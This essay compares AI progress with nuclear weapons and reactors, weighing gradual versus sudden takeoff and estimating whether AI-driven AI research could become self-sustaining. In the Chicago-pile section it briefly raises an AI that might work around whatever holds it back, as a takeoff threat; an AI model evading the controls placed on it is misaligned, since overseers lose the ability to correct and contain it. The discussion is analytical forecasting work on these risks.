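AI developers also get results much sooner. A French reactor took between five and ten years to build, so engineers often had to start the next one before they had learned much from the last. AI companies release new models every few months, so they have many more chances to correct mistakes, and a rule introduced partway through a project is less likely to ruin it. But a six-month delay that would be barely noticeable in the history of nuclear power is a long one in AI.

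The largest difference between nuclear power and AI is how easily AI models can be copied. France could license an American reactor design, but it still had to pay for the concrete, steel and labour at every site. Once a company has trained an AI model, it can copy the file for almost nothing, although running each copy still takes computing power. A government can stop the spread of reactors at any point by refusing permission for the next one. To stop the spread of an AI model, it would have to act before the company publishes the file for anyone to download, because nobody can reliably recall it afterwards.

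## Nuclear weapons: a jump in power, not in cost

Reactors and atomic bombs both get their energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. Reactors became slower and more expensive to build, whereas the first bombs worked straight away and two of them destroyed cities. Christiano named nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to his case for gradual progress, and they made the largest of the ten large jumps in AI Impacts' survey. There is still a reasonable case that the bomb arrived gradually, and some of the evidence for it comes from AI Impacts.

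### The calculation

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses the *relative effectiveness factor*, the mass of TNT that gives the same explosion as one unit of mass of the explosive. TNT itself has a factor of 1. Three records matter:

| Explosive | Date | Relative effectiveness factor |
|---|---|---|
| Gunpowder | about 800 | 0.5 |
| Hexanitrobenzene, the most powerful chemical explosive before the bomb | 1942 | about 1.8 |
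| Fat Man, the Nagasaki bomb | 1945 | about 4,500 |

Fat Man weighed about 4.7 tonnes and exploded with the energy of 21,000 tonnes of TNT, which gives the 4,500.

Between gunpowder and hexanitrobenzene, explosives became 3.6 times as powerful for their weight. That is 1.85 doublings in about 1,140 years, or one every 620 years. Fat Man was 2,500 times as powerful for its weight as hexanitrobenzene, which is another 11.3 doublings. These took three years, compared with about 7,000 years at the old pace.

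The estimated size of the jump depends on which earlier trend we use, but it is large in each case. *The Biggest Technological Leaps* (Grace, 2015) put it at about 6,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. If we ignore gunpowder, the earlier progress looks faster. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Rick Korzekwa, 2022) says conventional explosives improved by 20 per cent over the century before 1945. At that rate, their power would double every 380 years, and the jump would equal about 4,300 years of progress. If we assumed a straight-line trend instead, it would equal millions of years.

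The 7,000-year figure is probably inflated, because few people were trying to make chemical explosives more powerful. Alfred Nobel made his fortune from dynamite, which, as the blogger dynomight recounts in *Maybe there's a pattern here?*, was slightly less powerful than the pure nitroglycerin he had sold before, but vastly safer. Miners cared more about safety than about power per kilogram. But lack of effort can't account for the whole jump, because for the jump to fall below AI Impacts' threshold of ten years, chemical explosives would have had to double in power every fourteen months.

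### Why the jump was so large

A chemical explosive releases energy by rearranging the electrons that hold its atoms together, while fission splits the nucleus, where the forces are far stronger. A molecule of TNT releases about 10 electronvolts of energy. An atom of plutonium, the metal used in Fat Man, weighs about the same but releases about 200 million electronvolts.

Fat Man used only a small part of this 20-million-fold advantage. It contained about six kilograms of plutonium, and only about one kilogram split before the explosion blew the rest apart. That leaves a roughly three-million-fold advantage, the figure the philosopher Toby Ord gives for plutonium compared with TNT in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). The rest of the bomb weighed about 750 times as much as the plutonium, which reduces the advantage to 4,500-fold.

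Nuclear reactions release far more energy per kilogram than any chemical explosive, so chemists could not have closed the gap by improving their products. A nuclear bomb could waste nearly all of its available energy and still be more powerful than every earlier bomb. Little Boy, the Hiroshima bomb, split just over 1 per cent of its uranium but exploded with the energy of 13,000 tonnes of TNT.

AI Impacts therefore attributes the jump to the gap between chemical and nuclear energies, and not to the chain reaction. This is right about the size of the jump, but a bomb needs both. Radium also releases nuclear energy, over centuries, and nobody can blow anything up with it. Splitting one atom has no noticeable effect either, and Ord calculates that a useful explosion requires scaling it up by more than twenty powers of ten. The chain reaction does that in about a millionth of a second. (How abruptly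 a chain reaction starts in a reactor is a separate question.)

The war affected the timing of the jump more than its size. *Reflections on making the atomic bomb* suggests that without the American project the bomb would have come several years later, probably in several countries at about the same time. Under AI Impacts' formula, a ten-year delay would have reduced the 7,000-year jump by ten years.

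### The cost of an explosion

AI Impacts also looked for a jump in cost, since some theories of gradual progress predict smooth costs much more confidently than smooth gains in power per kilogram. Its estimates are in 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| One more Nagasaki-type bomb, 1946 | $16,800 |
| Average of the nine bombs built by 1946, including development and factories | $111,000 |
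| 3,000 weapons planned in 2013 | $400 |

On these figures, the first atomic bombs were a more expensive explosive than TNT. By 2013 the cost had fallen 42-fold from the $16,800, halving about every twelve years, which is a fast but fairly ordinary rate of improvement.

However, the data are very weak. The $16,800 figure comes from an anecdote in which an admiral asked the pilot, just before take-off for Nagasaki, what his bomb had cost, and the pilot said about $25 million. The count of nine bombs comes from a question-and-answer website that cites a book. The 2013 figure assumes that every weapon would be new and yield 50,000 tons, but some may have been refurbished, and one of the bombs due for replacement could yield up to 360,000 tons.

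The TNT price comes from congressional hearings that AI Impacts dates to 1920. But the hearings in its footnote concerned a bill for 1918, when overall prices were about a quarter lower than in 1920. Adjusting for inflation from 1918 would raise the cost of TNT to nearly $14,000 a ton, close to Fat Man's marginal cost per ton of TNT equivalent. The TNT price also covers only the explosive, while the nuclear figures include the whole bomb.

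Ord's figures, however, suggest that the uranium bomb cost more than TNT for the same explosive energy. He estimates that running the uranium plants cost $97 million per bomb in the dollars of the time, excluding the cost of building the plants. With AI Impacts' adjustment for inflation, that comes to about $100,000 per ton of TNT equivalent, or seven to ten times the price of TNT.

Cost per ton also flatters nuclear weapons, because a single large explosion wastes much of its energy on places it has already flattened. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows only with the cube root of its energy. A 20,000-ton bomb therefore damages about 740 times the area that a one-ton bomb does, whereas 20,000 one-ton bombs, spread out, would damage 20,000 times the area. (Heat and radiation add to the nuclear bomb's effect.)

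AI Impacts could not calculate a jump in cost because it had no series of earlier prices to show a trend. The cost estimates are likely to be several times too high or too low. But power per kilogram rose 2,500-fold, and only an enormous error could hide a change that large in cost.

### The case for gradual development

The project that produced the bomb was long, expensive and full of intermediate steps. Most of the dates here come from Ord.

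| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1933 | The physicist Leo Szilard thinks of a chain reaction driven by neutrons |
| December 1938 | Otto Hahn discovers fission in Berlin |
| February 1940 | Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, in Britain, calculate that a bomb might need very little uranium-235 |
| July 1941 | The MAUD committee, set up by Britain, reports that a bomb is feasible |
| September 1942 | The United States gives its project top priority and puts General Leslie Groves in charge |
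| December 1942 | The first reactor runs in Chicago |
| July 1945 | The United States tests a bomb in New Mexico |
| August 1945 | It bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| 1949 | The Soviet Union tests a bomb |
| 1952 | The United States tests a hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from joining light atoms |

The hardest part was getting the explosive. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that works in a bomb. It is chemically identical to the rest, so engineers had to separate it by the tiny difference in weight between the atoms. The plants that did this took more than half of the project's budget. Engineers tried several methods in parallel and realised only late in the war that they could chain them together, using each for the stage where it worked best. They also made plutonium in reactors. Plutonium is much easier to separate but much harder to explode,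 because the bomb has to crush it inwards with precisely shaped charges.

Ord puts the total cost of the Manhattan Project at $1.83 billion, equal to nine days of American war spending. At its peak in 1944, the project took about 0.4 per cent of national output. It employed more than 125,000 people in June of that year, and around half a million worked on it at some point. The United States spent over a hundred times as much on developing the bomb in the last three years as in the three before.

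More money could not have produced the bomb much earlier. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) argues that even if the United States had spent 40 per cent of its output on nuclear research in 1932, it probably would not have had a bomb by 1935. Nobody yet knew which problems to fund. By 1942 scientists had divided the task into parts, such as uranium separation and explosive lenses, that thousands of people could work on at once.

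The finished weapons did not immediately dominate warfare. In March 1945, about 280 American bombers burned much of Tokyo in one night, killing about 100,000 people. The Hiroshima bomb killed about 70,000 at once and 140,000 within five months. The nine bombs built by 1946 had a combined yield of about 180,000 tons, roughly 5 per cent of the 3.4 million tons of bombs that Allied aircraft dropped during the war. A graph of the total destruction that air forces could inflict would show only a small rise in 1945.

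The danger to civilisation also took time to develop. Only one country had the bomb until 1949, hydrogen bombs came in the 1950s, and the two superpowers had intercontinental missiles only around 1960. But a lasting increase in the rate of progress followed the initial jump in power. According to *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015), the best weapon of 1960 was five million times as powerful as TNT for its weight. Power for weight had doubled ten times in the fifteen years after Nagasaki, or once every eighteen months, whereas chemical explosives had taken 620 years per doubling.

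This history shows that the preparation was gradual, but Christiano's argument requires a weaker version with almost as large an effect. At the end of 1944, the United States had spent most of the money but had no atomic weapon of any strength, and the unfinished bomb had no effect on the war. A bomb with half the necessary uranium would not produce half the explosion. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Yudkowsky's view that no "slightly worse nuke" came first as a warning.

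The raid on Tokyo is better evidence for the gradualist. Christiano's view requires only an earlier system that does the same job less well, and fleets of bombers could already destroy cities. By the summer of 1945, anyone tracking what an air force could do to a city in a night had plenty of warning, but they could not have learned from the trend that one aircraft would soon be enough.

### Why the first bomb was not a feeble one

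Korzekwa, who studied the cases in AI Impacts' survey, noticed that the first version of a new technology is almost always terrible. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first laser was too dim to photograph for publication. Engineers attempting something new usually ignore every requirement except making it work, then use what they learn to make it practical.

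He calls the atomic bomb the clearest exception he knows. Engineers on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, had to produce a usable weapon quickly, in secret and from extremely scarce materials, so they solved many practical problems before they exploded anything. He thinks that without those constraints they would probably have built at least one test device that was useless as a weapon.

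A reader of Korzekwa's essay disagreed strongly, arguing that getting the uranium and plutonium was the hardest part and that a bomb needs a minimum amount of either to explode at all. The reader added that nobody would gather that much to make a deliberately weak explosion, and that designers later had to work hard to build nuclear weapons as small as large conventional ones. Korzekwa answered that a less advanced first device would have been bigger and heavier, not weaker. One early plutonium design would have been too long to fit in an aircraft.

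The reader replied that Little Boy was this sort of crude, heavy, inefficient prototype, yet it far outdid any conventional bomb. Korzekwa agreed that this was a fair point, but noted that Little Boy used about a billion dollars' worth of uranium, which gave its makers a strong reason to get it right the first time. He compared it with the laser, which had at least as large a physical advantage over other lamps. The first laser was nevertheless of little use, because building another was cheap and its makers had less reason to get the first one right.

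Both explanations seem to be needed. Physics guaranteed that any bomb that exploded properly would be enormously powerful, and the price of the material discouraged anyone from making one too heavy to use. The hydrogen bomb supports Korzekwa's explanation. When the United States was no longer rushing to finish a weapon before a war ended, it first built an impractical version, a 1952 device that weighed more than 70 tonnes and that no aircraft could carry.

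A commenter on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, a record of the 2021 exchanges between Yudkowsky, Christiano and others, offers another reason. The theory came before the bomb, so the engineers could calculate what would work. Thomas Savery, by contrast, built his steam engine in 1698, 126 years before Sadi Carnot worked out the theory of how efficient an engine can be. The commenter goes too far in concluding that the first bombs were close to the best that physics allowed, since weapons had become about a thousand times more powerful for their weight by 1960. But theory does help explain why such a complicated device worked at its first test.

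Korzekwa concludes that new AI abilities will usually appear first in poor systems, but that a multi-billion-dollar state effort could produce a first version that is already dangerous. He presents his patterns as impressions and thinks there is about an even chance that at least one is mostly wrong.

### Was cost the right thing to measure?

The same reader accused people who cite the cost figures of searching for a measure that shows no jump. Someone can nearly always find one. On this view, the important fact after 1945 was that physics allows a weapon a million times as energetic as a chemical one.

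AI Impacts had a reason to look at cost that did not depend on what it found. Christiano's argument assumes that people invest in whatever pays, so if it is right, value for money is the measure that should improve smoothly. But air forces wanted to destroy targets before the enemy shot down their bombers, rather than to get the most explosive energy per dollar, so the energy one aircraft could deliver mattered a great deal.

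The explosive power that one bomber could deliver jumped sharply with the atomic bomb. The B-29, which carried both atomic bombs, could carry at most about nine tonnes of ordinary bombs. Fat Man delivered the equivalent of 21,000 tonnes. Even if bomb loads had been doubling every five years, an increase that large would have taken more than fifty years. This measure doesn't depend on hindsight, because engineers had already been trying to increase bomb loads for three decades.

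Ord acknowledges that including delivery costs might also make the atomic bomb look cheaper, though he has no good figures for them. American officials had decided by 1950 that nuclear weapons were good value, but according to a Brookings Institution study quoted by AI Impacts, nobody ever checked whether they were.

Ord thinks the bomb's most remarkable military effect was on morale. It was new and terrifying, and Japan announced its surrender six days after Nagasaki. It is hard to say how much the bomb contributed to the surrender, because the Soviet Union attacked Japanese forces in Manchuria the day Nagasaki was bombed. Not everyone agreed that the weapon had changed the world. *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, which introduces a paper on the history of the bomb, reports that leading scientists called for international control or even world government, but President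 Truman was only half persuaded.

The bomb should therefore count as a discontinuity in the power of weapons, even though it brought no visible jump in value for money. A gradualist who makes claims only about cost can keep the theory, but can no longer find it reassuring, because smooth costs did not prevent a sudden change in what one aircraft could do.

### What the experts forecast

The scientists closest to the subject often made forecasts that were badly wrong, though not always in the same direction. Several of the best-known quotations appear in Richard Rhodes's histories of the bomb, which Ord cites with page numbers.

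Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, said in 1933 that anyone who expected power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". Szilard read a report of the speech and thought of the chain reaction soon afterwards, perhaps the same day. Rutherford kept repeating the claim until he died in 1937. He may not have fully believed it, since he privately told a minister that nuclear energy might one day be decisive in war.

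In 1939 Niels Bohr thought a nuclear bomb was impossible because, he said, nobody could make one without turning the United States into "one huge factory". When he later saw the American plants, he joked that he had been right. The project did require industry on an extraordinary scale, but it used only about 0.2 per cent of the country's workforce and 0.02 per cent of its land.

Estimates of how much uranium a bomb needs varied even more. In May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin published an estimate of 44 tons, or 13 tons with a surrounding layer to reflect neutrons back. Nine months later Frisch and Peierls estimated a pound or two for a different and much better design, which used nearly pure uranium-235 and fast neutrons. Little Boy used 64 kilograms, although less than half of that would have been enough.

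The MAUD report of 1941 predicted that ten kilograms of uranium would explode with the force of 3,600 tons of TNT, which is about right per kilogram. But it greatly underestimated the cost. It estimated $20 million for a plant that could supply ten bombs a year, and the American uranium plants cost more than forty times as much. In 1939 Bohr had thought that the effort required ruled out a bomb, but by 1941 the insiders who believed in the bomb were underestimating that effort.

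Enrico Fermi, who later built the first reactor, thought of the possibility of a chain reaction within days of hearing about fission, though he is the most popular example of an expert who failed to foresee what was coming. Szilard recalled that in 1939 Fermi considered it "conservative" to play the possibility down, while Szilard considered it conservative to assume the worst and take precautions. The story that Fermi put the chance at 10 per cent also comes from Szilard, who was the other party to the argument and recorded his recollections long afterwards. Writers on AI also repeat a claim that Fermi thought nuclear power was fifty years away. Yudkowsky, who passed it on in a 2017 essay, admitted that he had not kept the citation, so the claim should not count as evidence.

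Even in 1945 the Manhattan Project's scientists disagreed widely about how large the first explosion would be, and Korzekwa notes that some expected the device to fail. But their managers scheduled the work well. The uranium and plutonium bombs required different designs, yet the United States dropped them three days apart. Ord attributes this partly to luck and partly to a budget that let the managers put more resources into whichever bomb was falling behind.

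Physics was a better guide to the size of the jump than the history of explosives was. By the 1930s, measurements of the weights of atoms showed roughly how much energy would come from splitting a heavy one. This partly supports Shah's belief that people could have predicted nuclear weapons. But Rutherford also knew about this energy, and that knowledge didn't help him predict when, or whether, anyone would be able to release it.

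### Who could see it coming

The possibility of a bomb was public at first. Szilard tried to persuade other physicists to keep quiet about the chain reaction, but a French team published its results in *Nature* in March and April 1939. On 29 April *The New York Times* ran an article about possible fission explosions, and German officials held a secret meeting on the subject the same day. Germany, Britain, the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan all eventually started programmes.

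After physicists realized that a bomb might be possible, they still had to work out how to build one, and they made mistakes. The Americans spent two years assuming that a uranium bomb should use slow neutrons, which would have made it fizzle, until the British corrected them. Soviet physicists thought a reactor would need enriched uranium, because they had considered only a uniform mixture of uranium and the material that slows neutrons down. The Germans mismeasured graphite, rejected it for their reactors and never found the mistake. Lyman Briggs, who ran the early American committee, filed the MAUD report away without showing it to his scientists. They learned of it only when Mark Oliphant, a physicist on the British project, flew to the United States to ask why nobody had replied.

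Secrecy then hid most of the evidence. Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish his findings on graphite, and persuaded another physicist to hold back a letter that explained how to make what we now call plutonium. But in 1940 Soviet scientists noticed that prominent American physicists had stopped publishing in journals, and concluded that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

The Soviet government also had spies, who passed on about 10,000 pages of information. The American public knew almost nothing, and Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. The bomb therefore surprised most people, but Groves had been working to a timetable, and the bomb confirmed what Stalin had been reading about for years.

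One of the most valuable secrets was that a bomb could work. Governments had hesitated to pay for one because they might spend a fortune and get nothing. Hiroshima removed that doubt, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme at once. It tested its own bomb four years later. Ord reports that historians often credit Soviet spies with saving the programme one or two years.

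## The chain reaction as a model of AI improving AI

People who compare AI to nuclear fission may mean the jump in explosive power in 1945, or they may mean what happens inside a single pile of uranium. A pile does very little as you add material until it reaches a critical size, when it starts a reaction that keeps growing. Grace pointed out in 2015 that Yudkowsky's comparison was with the pile. He suggested that AI able to improve AI might also reach a critical level, after which each improvement would lead to more, faster than people could follow.

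Grace argues that the behaviour of the pile explains very little of the jump in 1945. Older explosives also relied on chain reactions, so nuclear energy is what set the bomb apart, and she sees no obvious equivalent of that in AI. She also argues that the jump would have been large even if the need for a critical mass had not ruled out small, weak nuclear bombs. Nobody knew that concentrating uranium mattered until after the discovery of fission in 1938. Had bombs become steadily stronger from then until 1945, each of those years would still have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate.

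This is a good argument about the size of the 7,000-year jump, but the seven years it treats as negligible matter to anyone hoping for a warning. The critical mass is one reason no weaker atomic bomb came first.

### The Chicago pile

Whether a chain reaction grows depends on the *multiplication factor*, k, which is the average number of new fissions caused by each fission. Each fission releases neutrons that can split other atoms, but some neutrons escape or hit something else, so k can be less than 1. After n generations, the number of fissions per generation is kⁿ times its starting value. After 100 generations, it is 0.37 times its starting value if k = 0.99 and 2.7 times if k = 1.01. After 1,000, the first reaction has practically died out and the second is about 21,000 times as strong as when it started.

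A pile below the threshold still gives some warning, because the number of neutrons in it rises as k approaches 1. Uranium atoms occasionally split on their own, which supplies a trickle of new neutrons. The pile multiplies this supply by 1 + k + k² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − k). The multiplier is 10 at k = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) describes how Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in December 1942. They stacked bricks of uranium and graphite, and each layer raised k because neutrons met more uranium before they escaped. Fermi had calculated that the reaction would sustain itself somewhere between layers 56 and 57, so the team held it back with rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. Then they pulled out one rod six inches at a time, and after each step the neutron level rose and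 settled. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod pulled out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the level would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes and had grown about 16,000-fold when the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

By Yudkowsky's figures, k was 1.0006, so each doubling took about 1,150 generations. The generations were slow because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons, the *delayed neutrons*, came from fragments that broke down some time after the fission. Without them k was only 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out, so it could grow only as fast as the delayed neutrons arrived. Yudkowsky calculates that if the immediate, or *prompt*, neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, too fast for anyone to control by moving a rod by hand. In a nuclear explosion k may be about 2.3. At that rate, it takes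 fewer than 70 generations for one fission to lead to as many fissions as there are atoms in a kilogram of plutonium.

The pile changed only slightly and gradually. It was already nearly critical earlier that afternoon, and pulling the control rod out the last twelve inches turned a reaction that leveled off into one that kept growing.

### Yudkowsky's objection to trend lines

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task could design even better machines, and that this would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky treats it as an open question how much more intelligence an AI gets back when it puts its intelligence into improving AI.

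He describes three possible answers, using k as a metaphor. If k is below 1, each improvement takes so much more effort than the last that the process stops. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the world economy, perhaps until output doubles every few months, and people have some time to react. He attributes roughly this view to Hanson. If prompt k is far above 1, an AI can quickly rewrite its own software or obtain more computers, without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories.

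Yudkowsky says in a footnote that he is not arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent. He also names two differences that make AI more worrying than the pile. An AI might work around whatever is holding it back, whereas uranium bricks don't push the cadmium rod back out. And Fermi understood neutrons well enough to know in advance when the reaction would stop levelling off. Someone who only extended the graph of earlier readings would have expected it to level off again.

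Yudkowsky makes a similar objection to extending Moore's law. He once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why Kurzweil's chart showed computers improving at the same pace even after they had a billion times the computing power of a human brain. Human engineers, whose brains were not getting any faster, had produced the original trend. If the researchers ran on the chips they designed, one doubling in 18 months would make the next take nine months and the one after that four and a half. Chips would become infinitely fast after 36 months. Yudkowsky doesn't take this literally, but he thinks it shows that progress would speed up. Minds that thought a million times faster than ours would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, so he doubts that they would still need 18 months to design the next chip.

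The objection applies to all four technologies, because none of their histories shows what happens when a product takes over the research that improves it. Solar panels, reactors and bombs don't design their successors. Computers come closest, because engineers can't lay out billions of transistors without software, but people still did most of the thinking.

Hanson answered that new theories about the distant future are very easy to invent, and that we should rely on ideas that have already worked on cases we know well. He preferred to extrapolate from earlier changes in the rate of economic growth, such as those that came with farming and industry. Yudkowsky replied that everyone who reasons this way picks a different reference class and gets a different answer.

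Yudkowsky's objection is a good reason to expect faster progress once AI does the research, but it does not establish how much faster. That depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find, which researchers have tried to measure.

### From k to r

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider AI that can do all the research needed to improve AI software, while the supply of chips stays fixed. The important number is r, which is how many times software performance doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. The calculation has three steps:

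1. For performance to double, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.
2. If research input grows in step with performance, software that is twice as good does research twice as fast.
3. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of language models has recently doubled about every six months. The table uses that as the length of the first doubling.

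| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 512 years |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 7.2 years |
| 1 | 1.00 | 5 years |
| 1.1 | 0.94 | 3.8 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.7 years |

The threshold at r = 1 differs from the one at k = 1. A chain reaction dies out below k = 1 and at first doubles at a constant rate above it. Software keeps improving even below r = 1, though more and more slowly, and above r = 1 each doubling takes less time than the last.

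*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes a 2008 argument by Yudkowsky that a self-improving system should either peter out or explode, because a soft takeoff would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns. The table suggests that the law need not be so exact. At r = 0.9 or r = 1.1, progress would look fairly steady through most of a thousandfold improvement.

Self-improvement also doesn't have to begin suddenly. The same essay argues that AI that speeds up research a little should come before AI that speeds it up a lot, so progress can accelerate smoothly until it becomes an explosion. A discontinuity would require something more, for example that AI is almost useless for research until it reaches a certain level of ability and can then do nearly all of it. Eth and Davidson do expect a burst of progress once AI can do all of the research, because companies could then run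 far more AI researchers than they have human ones. Whether progress keeps accelerating after that depends on the value of r.

Moore's law implies a high r. Chip density doubled about every two years while the number of researchers doubled about every ten, which gives an r of around 5. Ideas were getting harder to find, but far too slowly to cancel out the gain if each doubling of density had also doubled research effort. This supports Yudkowsky's objection, although it assumes that denser chips would have provided proportionally more research, and someone would still have had to build the factories.

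### What could weaken the loop

A constant r already assumes that every doubling takes more work than the last. But r will fall if ideas get harder to find even faster than that, as can happen when software approaches a physical or mathematical limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of low-level code that uses a chip at 50 per cent of its capacity. AI can make that code at most twice as efficient.

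AI may improve only some parts of AI development, which would limit the total gain, just as free fuel would have saved only part of the cost of nuclear electricity. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until it reaches a part that AI cannot improve. They also think AI could rapidly get better at work that is easy to check, such as optimising code, without becoming much more useful to the rest of the economy.

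The most disputed limit is computing power, which researchers need to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on final training runs and the rest on experiments. If good experiments need a fixed amount of computing, a hundred times as many AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. The shortage matters less if they can learn enough from smaller or better-chosen experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well research labour can replace computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues consider the results inconclusive.

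Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for experiments, so the same chips can run more of them. They say better algorithms also reduce the computing needed for training runs, which now take months and would otherwise slow every cycle. However, some improvements work well only in very large models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that rapid software progress might therefore end unless training runs keep growing. It also finds that some earlier studies underestimated software progress, which would make an explosion more likely, but it doesn't establish which of these two effects matters more.

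Better AI brings in revenue that can pay for more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this economic loop. In its simple simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years, assuming that AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. The economic loop works rather like delayed neutrons. If AI progress needs new chip factories to sustain itself, it can go no faster than people or machines can build them, but there is no such delay if software improvements are enough.

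### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson think r is probably above 1, because AI software seems to be improving faster than the research effort behind it is growing. Ho and Whitfill (2025) are less sure. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives ranges for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models that fall on both sides of 1, and lists serious problems with the data. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that frequent measurements of software research are rare, even outside AI.

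Cunningham and colleagues calculate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. (Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability.) They assume that both triple every year, which makes r equal to 1. But they also list other estimates of the growth in efficiency, and these change the answer a great deal:

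| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r if research effort triples each year |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (initial training of the largest models) | 0.8 |
| 3-fold (initial training) | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of training) | 1.1 |
| 10-fold (all stages of training) | 2.1 |

Some models of an intelligence explosion rest on even weaker evidence. One reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* complained that half the inputs to one of its estimates were guesses by five employees of AI companies. He worried that the formal presentation would make the guesses look like evidence.

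### Has the loop passed the threshold?

Because AI so far does only part of the research, whether progress sustains itself depends on both r and how much each improvement in AI adds to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues measure improvement with the ECI and find that a gain of roughly 15 per cent in algorithmic efficiency raises the index by one point. If r is 1, a lasting gain of 15 per cent in efficiency takes about 15 per cent more research effort. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15 per cent.

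They estimate the actual figure is no more than about 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9 per cent a point, compounded.

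Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high, and METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a note by two of the paper's authors, calls the calibration very loose. In a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, technical workers said that AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Research effort also includes computing power. If labour accounted for a third of research spending, a fourfold gain in labour productivity would raise total effort by only about 59 per cent, or 3 per cent a point.

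Other reasonable assumptions put the loop above the threshold. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent. The average may also hide a recent acceleration. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight of the 16 points, each of those eight corresponds to a 19 per cent gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is increasing, and METR's note says that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration".

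A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress, just as a pile with k below 1 still multiplies its supply of neutrons. At 9 per cent a point, the loop's strength is about 0.56, where 1 is self-sustaining. If it stayed at that strength, software progress from hiring and extra research computing would eventually be about 2.3 times as fast as without AI's help (1/(1 − 0.56)). At 3 per cent a point, it would be only about 1.2 times as fast. If the loop strengthens gradually, people should see progress accelerate before the loop becomes self-sustaining. But a new model that was much better at research could take the loop from well below the threshold to well above it in one step.

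The companies' own figures for 2026 suggest that the loop is getting stronger. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude writes 80 per cent of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5 per cent before the preview of its coding tool, and that code output per person has risen eightfold. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic test of choices that come up in AI research, in which Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months.

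These numbers come from companies that sell AI, and most of the numbers measure activity, not discoveries. Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much progress if most of the code is routine or experiments still have to wait for chips. A 100-fold rise in a share means little without the starting share, which OpenAI did not give. The test of research choices is more informative because it concerns judgement, which many people expected to be harder for AI than writing code.

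Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that much of an AI researcher's work is tasks that take a person a few hours, which the best models can increasingly do alone. He gives a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human help. Forecasters whom METR surveyed in August 2025 were more cautious about a related question. The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines more chips with better software, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) gave 8 per cent.

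## Deciding which differences from AI matter

AI differs from each of the four technologies in so many ways that anyone can find grounds to dismiss a comparison they dislike. A difference matters to the dispute over takeoff only if it affects whatever made the older technology improve smoothly or jump. For instance, the fact that AI has thousands of uses and an atomic bomb has one makes AI much harder to regulate, but doesn't help much in predicting how abruptly AI will improve.

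Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI policy from nuclear history. Hatz argues that the differences critics often cite to reject such comparisons can themselves be useful, since you learn something by working out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Differences can inform forecasts too. For example, AI models take far less time to build than reactors, which is a reason to doubt that AI would stall as nuclear power did.

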